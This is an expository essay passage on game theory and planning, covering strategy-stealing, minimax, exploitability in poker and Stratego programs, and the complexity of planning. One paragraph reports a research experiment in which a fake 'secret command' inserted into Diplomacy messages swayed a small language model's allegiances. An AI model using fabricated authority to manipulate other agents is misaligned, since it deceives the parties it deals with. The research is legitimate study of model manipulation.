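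Morton's fork applies the same idea to taxation. John Morton was Lord Chancellor to Henry VII of England. According to a tradition that Francis Bacon recorded more than a century later, Morton held that people who lived lavishly could afford to give the king money, and that people who lived frugally must have savings. The argument is poor, since some people live frugally because they have no money, but it worked because the king had the power to collect.

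TV Tropes treats Morton's fork as the basic mechanism of the Xanatos gambit. In one of its examples, from the animated series *Code Geass*, a government agrees to let a masked rebel called Zero go into exile, and a million people then turn up dressed as him. The government can exile them all, which lets Zero keep his followers, or massacre them, which would provoke a revolt and ruin its reputation abroad. Zero gains from either reply. But the government could also have made everyone unmask, or sent the crowd home and reopened the talks. The fork works only if those replies are worse for the government than they look.

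### A winning strategy that nobody can see

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a winning strategy exists without finding any of its moves. Hex is a game on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. When the board is full, exactly one player has connected their sides, because a player can block the opponent only by building an unbroken wall of stones, which connects the player's own sides. Hex therefore has no draws, and by backward induction one of the players has a winning strategy.

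In the late 1940s the mathematician John Nash showed that the first player must have a winning strategy. Suppose instead that the second player had one.

1. The first player places a stone anywhere and then pretends to be the second player, ignoring that stone and following the second player's winning strategy.
2. If the strategy calls for the cell that the extra stone already occupies, the first player places another stone anywhere, and that becomes the extra stone.
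3. An extra stone can never hurt in Hex, since it can only help to connect one's own sides.
4. The first player therefore wins. But the second player was supposed to have a winning strategy, and both players cannot win.

This is called a strategy-stealing argument. It doesn't work for chess, where an extra move can hurt a player who would be safe if allowed to pass. It also doesn't show anyone how to play Hex, because the stolen strategy doesn't exist. On a large board, the first player knows that a perfect plan exists but still has to guess the next move.

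### Matching pennies

Chess and Hex players can see the whole board, but in many contests the players choose without seeing each other's choice, and then there may be no winning strategy. In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same time. The planner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

| Planner's coin | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
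| Heads | +1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | +1 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains what the other loses. A player's security level is the best result the player can guarantee whatever the others do. If the planner always shows heads, or always shows tails, an opponent who notices can win every time, so the security level is −1.

Tossing the coin improves on this. If the planner shows heads with probability p, the average payoff is 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. An opponent who knows p picks whichever is lower, which leaves the planner with −|2p − 1|. This reaches its maximum of 0 at p = 1/2. The planner's security level is therefore an average payoff of 0, although the planner still gets a payoff of −1 in about half of the rounds.

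The opponent can also toss a coin, which stops the planner from averaging more than 0. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the two limits always meet in a zero-sum game with two players and finitely many strategies. If x and y are the players' policies, which may include random choices, and u(x, y) is the planner's average payoff, then

maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y).

The left side is the most the planner can secure if the opponent knows x and replies to it. The right side is the least the opponent can hold the planner to if the planner knows y. Game theorists call their common value the value of the game. The equation implies that a planner can announce the best random policy without losing anything, as long as the result of each toss stays secret.

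### Why equal players cannot both expect to win

A zero-sum game is symmetric if both players have the same options and would swap payoffs if they swapped policies. If u(x, y) is the planner's expected gain when the planner uses policy x and the opponent uses policy y, this means u(x, y) = −u(y, x). When both use the same policy x, u(x, x) = −u(x, x), so u(x, x) = 0. The opponent can therefore hold the planner's expected gain to zero by copying the planner's policy, so no policy guarantees a positive expected gain. By the minimax theorem, some policy guarantees an expected gain of at least zero.

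Hex is not symmetric, because the first player has an advantage, but tossing a coin for the first turn makes it symmetric. "Equal" here means that the rules give each side the same options and information. The players may still differ greatly in skill, and a weaker player may not find the reply that holds the stronger one to zero. But that reply exists, so a planner who expects to win a symmetric contest is relying on the opponent to miss it.

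### The disclosure test

A pool hustler deliberately loses the first game, and a stake of 1, to convince a stranger that he plays badly. He expects one of two replies. If the stranger plays on at the hustler's suggested stake, the hustler will finish the evening 3 ahead. If the stranger gets overconfident and insists on a higher stake, the hustler will finish 4 ahead.

| Stranger's reply | Hustler | Stranger |
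|---|---|---|
| Plays on | +3 | −3 |
| Raises the stake | +4 | −4 |
| Takes the 1 and goes home | −1 | +1 |

If the stranger had only the first two replies, the hustler would be guaranteed a gain of at least 3. The third reply is to go home, and then the hustler loses 1. The plan may still be a good bet, because if the stranger goes home with probability q, the hustler's average gain is at least 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q, which is positive as long as q is below 3/4. But if somebody at the bar tells the stranger what is going on, the stranger goes home and the hustler loses 1, however small q was.

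This suggests a test for any plan directed at another person: would it still work if the target knew it? In a zero-sum game, this disclosure test is the same as the test for a guaranteed gain against every reply. A target who knows policy x will choose the reply that is worst for the planner, so the planner gets minᵧ u(x, y). If that is above the baseline, the plan beats the baseline against every reply. If it is not, at least one reply spoils the plan. (With random choices the gain is only guaranteed on average, and the target learns the odds but not the result of the toss.)

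A plan that fails the test can still be good, but it succeeds only if it stays secret or the target makes mistakes, and the planner needs some reason to expect one or the other.

The test also shows why guaranteed gains at somebody else's expense are rare. If the target can refuse to take part, so that neither side gains or loses anything, no zero-sum plan can guarantee a gain. A reliable trap therefore needs a target who cannot leave, or who would do even worse by leaving. For example, Black cannot pass when White's knight forks the king and rook, and Henry VII's subjects could not opt out of his rule.

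TV Tropes describes a fictional trap that works even after its targets discover it. In *Black Lagoon*, an old Nazi secretly sets two groups to recover the same painting from a sunken submarine, so that he gets it whichever group wins. Two members of one crew figure out his plan, but this makes no difference because the crew needs the fee and would lose its reputation if it betrayed an employer.

### The infield fly rule

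Baseball once had a trap that worked even though everybody understood it. Suppose runners are on first and second, nobody is out, and the batter hits an easy high ball to an infielder. If the infielder catches it, the batter is out and the runners must return to their bases. If the ball drops, the runners must advance to make room for the batter. The infielder can wait to see what the runners do before deciding whether to catch it.

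| Runners | Infielder catches the ball | Infielder lets it drop |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near their bases | 1 out | Often 2 outs |
| Run for the next base | Often 2 outs | 0 or 1 out |

If the runners stay, the infielder lets the ball drop and his team throws them out at the next bases. If they run, he catches it and his team throws to the bases they left. Either way, his team can usually get two outs, where a routine catch would get one.

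The trap works because the infielder sees what the runners do before he chooses. He is like a player in matching pennies who sees the other coin before putting down his own, and so can win every round. If both sides had to choose at the same moment, the runners could make him guess.

Runners had no good reply within the rules, so in the 1890s baseball changed them. Today, if there are runners on first and second or on all three bases, and fewer than two outs, the umpire declares the batter out as soon as it is clear that an infielder could catch the ball with ordinary effort. The runners no longer have to advance, so the infielder gains nothing by dropping the ball. A planner whose trap works every time should expect its victims to try to change the rules, particularly if they have a say in them.

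### When the offer is a warning

A target may learn a good deal even if nobody discloses the plan, because the planner's willingness to make an offer is itself evidence. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, ask whether a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop should use it to speculate. They prove that under certain assumptions the trader can't profit from it:

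- Before the private information arrives, the traders have already made every trade that could benefit one of them without harming another.
- Nobody likes risk for its own sake.
- The traders agree on how to interpret new information, even if they started with different opinions about the crop.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

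Private information then cannot produce a trade that anybody strictly prefers to no trade. If everyone is at least slightly averse to risk, they do not trade at all. The proof is by contradiction. If a certain situation would make it common knowledge that a trade benefits somebody and harms nobody, the traders could have agreed in advance to make that trade whenever the situation arose. That agreement would have been an improvement, which the first assumption rules out.

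Their worked example is a bet between two people. To make it concrete, suppose that Anna wins 1 from Ben if a crop fails and Ben wins 1 from Anna if it thrives. There are five possible signals about the crop, with these probabilities:

| Signal | Crop fails | Crop thrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Anna can tell only whether the signal is 1–2, 3–4 or 5, and Ben only whether it is 1–3 or 4–5. Suppose the signal is 3. Anna knows it is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of failure at 2/3. Ben knows it is 1, 2 or 3 and puts the chance of a good crop at 2/3, so both want to bet.

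But Ben would refuse after signal 1, because the crop would probably fail. So if Anna sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the signal must be 2, which favours Ben, and Anna should refuse. In the same way, Anna would refuse after signal 5, so Ben should refuse when he sees "4 or 5". So both would accept only after signal 3, when the chances are even. The bet is then worth nothing to either of them, and even a slight dislike of risk would make them refuse it.

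Milgrom and Stokey note that the economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

People trade on private information all the time, so some of the theorem's assumptions must often fail. Traders may want insurance or need cash, or they may interpret the same news differently. They may also stop reasoning too early. In the example, if Anna asks only whether Ben would accept after signals 3 and 4, she finds that he would accept after both, concludes that she learns nothing from his acceptance, and bets. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes everyone can calculate the equilibrium price, which leaves out how prices form.

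The objection limits how far the theorem applies to real markets, but planners still have reason to ask why someone is making them an offer, since a hustler's offer works best on people who don't ask.

### Plans that work better when known

A plan that involves other people need not be a trap, because both sides can gain from it. Suppose a cake costs the café 2 to make, the customer would pay up to 6 for it, and the price is 4. Both sides gain 2. The café can explain the whole plan to the customer, who will still want the cake. A customer who knows the cost might haggle for a larger share of the gain, but even if the price fell to 3, the café would still make 1.

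Some plans work only if the opponent knows about them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by visibly giving up options. Suppose a street has enough business for one café. A trader who opens there alone makes 5, two who both open lose 2 each, and a trader who stays out makes 0. If one trader signs a lease that nobody can cancel and makes sure the rival hears of it, the rival knows the trader can't back out. The rival would then lose 2 by opening, so the sensible choice is to stay out, and the trader makes 5.

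Giving up options can't raise a player's security level in any game, zero-sum or not, because the best of the remaining policies is never better than the best of the original set. The lease helps the trader only if the rival knows about it, because both want to avoid having two cafés on the street and only the rival can still prevent it.

The gain of 5 is still not guaranteed. The rival may have signed a lease on the same morning, may think the trader's lease has a way out, or may prefer losing 2 to giving in. In each case the trader loses 2 and can no longer choose the 0 that was available before.

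### What poker programs guarantee

Designers of poker programs quantify the disclosure test by measuring exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses on average against an opponent who replies to it as well as possible. A strategy with zero exploitability would pass the test because nobody could profit from knowing it.

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. According to course slides from Swarthmore College, even a perfect opponent would win less than one big blind (a compulsory bet) per thousand hands on average against their strategy. The slides also give the dealer an advantage of about a tenth of a big blind per hand, but this cancels out if the players take turns to deal, which makes the game symmetric, with a value of zero. The strategy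 can therefore expect to lose almost nothing against any opponent, but any real profit has to come from opponents' mistakes.

The standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation, which *SpinGPT* (2025) dates to 2007. A program plays against itself many times. At each decision, it tracks how much better each alternative would have done, a quantity called regret, and shifts towards the alternatives with the most regret. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

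Poker without fixed bet sizes is too large to solve this way in full. DeepStack and Libratus, which beat professionals in two-player matches in 2017, recalculated their strategies during play. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes the safety theorem behind this approach. A program starts from a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and refines the part it has reached. With two players, suitable refinement never makes the program more exploitable than the blueprint. The blueprint may be exploitable, though, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good result.

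### Three or more players

The two-player guarantees depend on the program losing whatever its opponent gains. With a third player, one opponent's gain may come from the other opponent, and even an exact equilibrium strategy may then lose. Facebook AI illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others.

Suppose three players choose positions on a clock face, and any arrangement with the players four hours apart is an equilibrium. One player calculates the equilibrium 12, 4 and 8, and takes 12. Another calculates 1, 5 and 9, and takes 1. The third calculates 3, 7 and 11, and takes 7. Each has followed an exact equilibrium, but the first two players are only one hour apart, while the third is five hours from the nearest player.

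Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, had no guarantee for this reason, but it played very well. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which developed it with Facebook, two leading professionals each lost to five copies of it over 5,000 hands. In another experiment, Pluribus came out ahead over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals drawn from a pool of 13. These results from 2019 are good evidence that it could beat those players, but they don't show a limit on how much it could lose to others, or to several opponents working together.

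Li and Huang have proved a conditional guarantee for games with more players. They measure the best-response gap, which is the most any single player could gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. After each refinement, their method calculates an upper limit on how much the gap could have grown, and the program keeps the blueprint if that limit is too high. They tested the method on two small three-player poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. Without the check, refinement widened the gap by more than a small tolerance in 80 percent of cases in Kuhn and 12 percent in Leduc. With the check, the program made no harmful refinements, but it also discarded many harmless ones. It accepted only 41 percent of the standard refinements in Kuhn and 86 percent in Leduc.

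A small best-response gap is a weaker assurance than low exploitability. It means that no player can gain much by switching strategies while the others keep theirs, but it doesn't limit how much the program can lose if an opponent switches anyway, whether by mistake or to help a third player.

Other recent work on games with more players either has the same limitation or lacks the theory. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that *counterfactual regret minimisation* came within 0.0045 of an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, although no theorem guarantees this. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Because an equilibrium might not win against several opponents, its developers judged it mainly by its results against elite humans. Solly won 48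 percent of 100 two-player hands, but 100 hands are too few to tell whether it was better or worse than they were.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They can make and break alliances, so a player's results depend heavily on whom the others attack. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which negotiated with human players in ordinary language, and Diplodocus, which played a version without negotiation. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus once entered an Austrian home centre early in a game, which players often treat as an act of war. He thought Diplodocus played at a new level, yet he matched its performance for a long time in one tournament.

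*DipLLM* (2025) tested Cicero, without negotiation or its search component, against a mixture of other programs. Cicero won 20.5 percent of its games, well above an equal share of one in seven, or 14.3 percent. But it was defeated more often than it won, in 29.4 percent of games.

General-purpose language models can play the full game too. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, but the scores measure performance only against those opponents. Such small models could also be easy to manipulate. In a separate experiment, the researchers told a model playing Turkey that it had a secret command that the others would obey. The command was fake, but inserting it into messages shifted the allegiances of another small model, Mistral-Small, more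 than twice as far as the best honest or dishonest persuasion did. This trick fails the disclosure test against anyone who knows that the command has no authority.

### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each side arranges 40 pieces in secret. In principle it has a security level like that of two-player poker, but there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so researchers rely mostly on playing records.

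Such records depend on what the opponents know. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported that DeepNash, a program designed to approximate an equilibrium, had reached the level of human experts. It won 42 of 50 games on a website. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that its opponents were far from the top level and did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. They therefore had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

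Sokota and colleagues gave their program, Ataraxos, a harder test against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, spread 20 games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them, and paid him extra for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Training it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

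This comes closer to a disclosure test than most matches do, but Niemeijer had to work out the strategy from the games he played. An opponent with a copy of Ataraxos could practise against it millions of times. Even then, the program would have some protection, because it chooses its starting arrangement at random and plays in a way that makes its pieces hard to identify. The amount of protection is unknown because nobody can calculate the best possible reply to it.

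Even a program that is better than any human loses individual games. In Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, Ataraxos beat Niemeijer by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar results for a two-player strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, losing about a quarter of its games to one and more than a third to the other.

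## How fast the contingencies multiply

The trader's table has two columns, so anyone can check a plan against it in a few seconds. A longer plan faces many more contingencies (events or replies that may each need their own response), and a guarantee has to cover them all.

### Counting outcomes and policies

If the trader's summer depends only on whether it is wet, there are two possible outcomes. If it also depends on whether a rival opens next door, there are four. Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the total, so n questions have 2ⁿ combinations of answers. Ten questions have 1,024 combinations, twenty have about a million, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

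Successive replies multiply in the same way. If an opponent has b possible replies at each step, there are b lines of play after one step, b² after two, and bᵈ after d. With ten replies per step, there are a thousand lines after three steps and a trillion after twelve.

The number of policies grows much faster still, because a policy needs an action for every sequence of observations the planner might have made so far. Suppose a planner makes ten decisions, each between two actions, and observes one of two signals after each decision. A fixed plan is a list of ten actions, so there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fixed plans. A policy has to settle much more:

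- At the first decision the planner has observed nothing, so the policy fixes one choice.
- At the second decision there are two possible observations, so it fixes two choices.
- The number doubles each time, reaching 2⁹ = 512 choices at the tenth decision.

The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 choices. Each can go two ways, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸.

With backward induction, the planner doesn't have to examine these policies one by one. The best choice may depend on the planner's earlier actions as well as on the signals, so each decision leads to the next in four possible ways, and the planner has to consider 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 situations. A laptop can do that almost instantly, but with thirty decisions instead of ten, there are about 4 × 10¹⁷ situations.

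### What more computing buys

If there are b possible replies at each step, a computer that can examine N lines of play can search to the depth d at which bᵈ = N, so d = log N / log b. With ten replies per step, a computer that can examine a trillion lines can search twelve steps ahead, and one a million times faster can search eighteen. The millionfold increase adds six steps whatever the starting depth, because each extra step multiplies the number of lines by ten.

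A millionfold increase in computing power lets a planner look about twenty steps further ahead if each step has two possible replies, but fewer than four if each has 35, roughly the number of legal moves in a typical chess position. Even if computing power doubled every year, a planner facing ten replies per step would gain one step about every three years and four months.

Better methods can help more than faster machines. The best-known method for games is alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that can't affect the decision. Suppose a player has found a move that guarantees a score of at least 3. The player then considers a second move and finds that one reply limits the score to 2. The second move can't guarantee more than 2, so the player can reject it without examining any other replies to it.

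To prove that a player can secure some result, you have to consider every reply by the opponent but only one good move by the player at each turn. The lines therefore multiply only on the opponent's turns, which are half of the steps. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) notes that, with b moves per step and d steps, this cuts the number of positions from about bᵈ to about b^(d/2) at best. You also need to prove that the player can't do better, which takes a similar search with the roles reversed. With ten moves per step and twelve steps, the two proofs involve about two million lines instead of a trillion.

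In the best case, then, pruning doubles the depth a computer can reach, so a millionfold increase in speed adds twelve steps instead of six. This requires the program to examine the best move first in every position, and a program that could always do that would hardly need to search. If a program examines the moves in the worst order, it prunes nothing.

The method also works for uncertain weather if the planner wants a guarantee. One loss in a wet summer is then enough to reject a plan, just as one good reply from an opponent is. A planner who wants the best average result can't reject a plan over one loss, because that loss may be rare and the gains in other outcomes large.

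### How hard planning is in the worst case

Whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth is a question for complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a computer needs as a problem gets bigger. The theory sorts yes-or-no problems, such as "does a plan exist that reaches this goal?", into classes. In the table, n is the length of the problem's description, and "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

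| Class | What its problems require at most |
|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time |
| EXP | Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps |
| NEXP | Exponential time to check a proposed solution, which may itself be exponentially long |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory |
| 2-EXP | Doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2ⁿ) steps |

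Each class includes the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP. Most experts believe that P is also smaller than NP and PSPACE, but nobody has proved either. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, which makes it at least as hard as any of them.

In the simplest kind of planning, the starting point is known and each action's effects are certain. Bylander (1994) analysed this case in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, using STRIPS, a standard notation that describes each action by its preconditions and effects. He showed that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

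Planning is hard partly because the shortest plan may be extremely long. Suppose a row of lamps starts with every lamp off. You can switch a lamp on only if every lamp to its right is on, and doing so turns those lamps off. The lamps count upwards in binary, so getting all n lamps on takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. At one step per second, thirty lamps take 34 years.

A computer can nevertheless search for such a plan with little memory. It tries every possible state as a halfway point, checking whether one plan of half the length reaches that state and another leads from there to the goal. It checks each half in the same way. Thirty halvings reduce a plan of about a billion steps to single steps, so the computer stores only about thirty halfway points at a time, though trying all the possible ones may take an enormous amount of time.

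Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The exact difficulty is still unknown when actions have only one of each, according to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. Bylander found some easy cases. A computer can find a plan in polynomial time if each action changes only one condition and never requires a condition to be false. A slightly modified version of a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks has this form. You can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks you want from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan can be much harder than finding any plan.

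### Planning with missing information

A planner who can't observe anything may still have a plan that always works. A robot without sensors, somewhere in a corridor ten cells long, can reach the left end by trying to move left nine times. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, studied such plans, which must "work in every foreseeable case". This is close to the TV Tropes definition of a Xanatos gambit, except that the plan must reach a goal in every case rather than produce a gain.

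Haslum and Jonsson proved that deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. The planner has to track the set of states the world might be in. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ states, and each can be in or out of the set, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets. Ten variables give 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ sets. A shortest plan never passes through the same set twice, but that only limits it to 2^(2ⁿ) steps. Haslum and Jonsson also found easier cases. If every action's effects are deterministic and do not depend on the unknown facts, the problem drops to PSPACE, however little the planner knows about the starting state.

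*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) completed the comparison for plans that must succeed with probability 1. If chance affects the results of actions but the planner can always see the current state, the problem is EXP-complete. With partial observation it is 2-EXP-complete, because the planner has to track sets of possible states and prepare a response to each observation.

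Planning with some information is therefore harder than planning with none, because sensors add more plans to consider. The planner is still no worse off for having sensors, since it can ignore them and use any plan that works without observation.

Without a limit on the plan's length, looking for a plan that succeeds at least 90 percent of the time is harder than looking for one that always succeeds. Rintanen cites a proof by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon that the 90 percent version is undecidable when the planner can't observe anything, meaning that no computer program can correctly determine in every case whether such a plan exists. Certain success depends only on which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of those. The chance of success depends on exact probabilities, which can take infinitely many values, and there is no general rule for determining when a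 longer plan will stop improving that chance. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable.

A plan can also succeed with probability 1 without any deadline by which success is certain. Rintanen's definition includes plans that repeat an action until it works, such as rolling a die until it shows a six.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied planners who want a good average result. In a Markov decision process, each action brings a reward and leads to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. If the planner can see the state, finding the best policy takes polynomial time. With partial observation the problem is PSPACE-complete, and with no observation it is NP-complete.

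These classes are lower than Rintanen's mainly because the problem's description lists every state. Thirty yes-or-no variables make a short description, but a list of their combinations has about a billion entries. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* uses the shorter description and places its problems in EXP and NEXP.

Computing in advance or accepting a policy that is only close to the best does not reliably avoid the difficulty. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that when the planner can observe only part of the situation, there is probably no way to carry out the best policy quickly as events unfold, even after unlimited computation in advance. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, no fast method can guarantee a policy close to the best unless widely held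 beliefs about complexity classes are wrong.

Planning is also hard for a team whose members see different things and can't talk to each other. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NEXP-complete, even if the team has only two members, they share the same goal, and their combined observations would reveal the full state of the world. Since P is smaller than NEXP, no polynomial-time method can solve every such problem.

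The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge grid with tiles, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Two agents each receive the location of one square and have to name a tile for it. Neither knows the other's square, and the squares may be neighbours. The only safe approach is to agree on a tiling of the whole grid beforehand. The number of squares grows exponentially with the length of their coordinates, so even short coordinates can require an enormous agreement. Conspirators who can't contact each other during a plot are in a similar position, though most plots have fewer combinations to settle.

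All these worst-case results show that no fast method solves every problem of a given kind, assuming in some cases that complexity classes differ as most experts believe, but they don't show that any particular problem is hard. Bylander proved that planning is hard in general by constructing planning problems whose actions simulate the steps of an arbitrary computation. A trader stocking a café is unlikely to face such a problem.

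### A short rule for every line of play

A plan can work in every outcome even when there are a great many of them. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the game can go 431,128 different ways, yet the player who moves first can always win by following one rule.

Write each heap in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones:

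| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The rule is to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Here only the twos column has an odd number, and reducing the heap of 3 to 1 fixes it. The heaps are then 1, 4 and 5, with two 1s in the fours column, none in the twos and two in the ones.

The opponent has to change exactly one heap, which changes at least one binary digit and makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make the columns even again by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digits in every odd column. The leftmost flipped digit goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. For example, if the opponent removes the whole heap of 5, the heaps are 1 and 4, and the first player reduces the 4 to 1. The opponent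 then takes one of the two remaining objects and the first player takes the last.

When no objects are left, every column is even. Only the first player leaves the columns even, so the first player makes the last move. The same rule works for three heaps of a million objects each. That game has about 10¹⁸ possible positions, but each heap's size takes only twenty binary digits to write.

The rule is a policy that covers every line of play without listing them. It exists because Nim has a structure that can't be seen from the number of lines. The rule doesn't guarantee a win from every starting position. With heaps of 1, 4 and 5, for example, the player to move loses against anyone who knows the rule.

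### Grouping and dividing outcomes

Most real problems have no rule as neat as Nim's, but a planner can often treat many outcomes as one. The 431,128 ways of playing from heaps of 3, 4 and 5 pass through only 120 positions, because different moves can lead to the same heaps. Who wins from a position doesn't depend on how the players reached it, so a planner needs to analyse it only once. Othello, in which players flip each other's stones on an eight-by-eight board, has roughly 10⁵⁸ possible games but only about 10²⁸ positions (Takizawa, 2023, *Othello is Solved*). Positions that are reflections or rotations of each other can share an analysis too.

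Grouping outcomes is safe only if they are equivalent for the plan's purposes. In checkers, a repeated position can be a draw, so the value of an arrangement of pieces may depend on the earlier moves. Schaeffer and colleagues had to develop a method to stop this from producing false draws. The trader's "wet summer" similarly grouped outcomes that were not equivalent.

A planner can also divide a problem into independent parts. Suppose a trader runs ten stalls in different towns, and each stall can have a good or a bad summer, which makes 1,024 combinations. If nothing at one stall affects another, the trader can plan for two cases at each stall, or twenty in all. If every stall makes money in both cases, the whole business is sure to make money.

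This simplification fails if the stalls share something that can run out. Ten stalls that rely on the same emergency fund may each be safe alone, but several having a bad summer at once could empty it. The trader then has to consider the combinations again, or at least how many stalls could have a bad summer together. LTCM's trades similarly shared its capital.

### Sampling the possible futures

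A planner can also reduce the work by examining a random sample of futures. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2001), Kearns, Mansour and Ng assume that the planner has a simulator, which takes a state and an action and produces a random next state. The planner tries each action several times from the current state, then does the same from each resulting state, for a chosen number of steps called the horizon. It then works back from the last step, averaging the results of each action and picking the best action at each state, until it has chosen what to do now.

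Kearns and colleagues proved that this can give a nearly optimal action even if the sample covers only a tiny fraction of the possible futures. Similarly, an opinion poll needs about the same number of people for a given accuracy in a country of ten million as in one of a hundred million.

The running time therefore doesn't depend on the number of states, but Kearns and colleagues note that it grows exponentially with the horizon. With k actions, C samples per action and a horizon of H steps, the simulator produces about (kC)ᴴ states at the last step. Two actions and ten samples per action give 20⁵ = 3.2 million states at a horizon of five, and about 10¹³ at a horizon of ten.

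Sampling also can't establish a guaranteed gain. If an action leads to disaster one time in a thousand, ten samples will miss the disaster 99 percent of the time.

### Checkers and Othello

Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the project began in 1989. The researchers worked from both ends of the game:

- Working backwards, they calculated the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 3.9 × 10¹³ positions in all.
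- Working forwards from the start, they searched roughly 10¹⁴ positions until the lines reached results they already knew.

The two numbers add up to less than a millionth of the number of positions. The researchers estimated that a forward search alone, with perfect alpha-beta pruning, would have had to examine about 10²¹ positions even under unrealistically favourable assumptions. Combining the two directions made the forward search about ten million times smaller.

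Checkers is "weakly solved", which means that researchers have a strategy for achieving the best possible result from the start. A game is "strongly solved" when they know the result of every position. Hex on a large board is only "ultra-weakly solved", because mathematicians know that the first player can win but not how.

In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a weak solution of Othello, which is also a draw. He first used a strong Othello program to estimate the value of all 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares and a legal move, counting symmetric ones as the same. He then picked 2,587 positions whose estimated results, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw. To confirm them, he had to solve about 1.5 billion later positions, each with 36 empty squares, which meant searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, this would take a single 3 GHz processor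 core roughly 1,300 years. He spread the work over a supercomputer.

He searched only about one position for every seven billion in the game. He acknowledges that hardware errors are possible but thinks one is very unlikely to have changed the result, and he released the programs and data so others can check them. He says his solution only just meets the standard for weakly solving a game, because his program still needs a lot of computation to find the right move in some positions.

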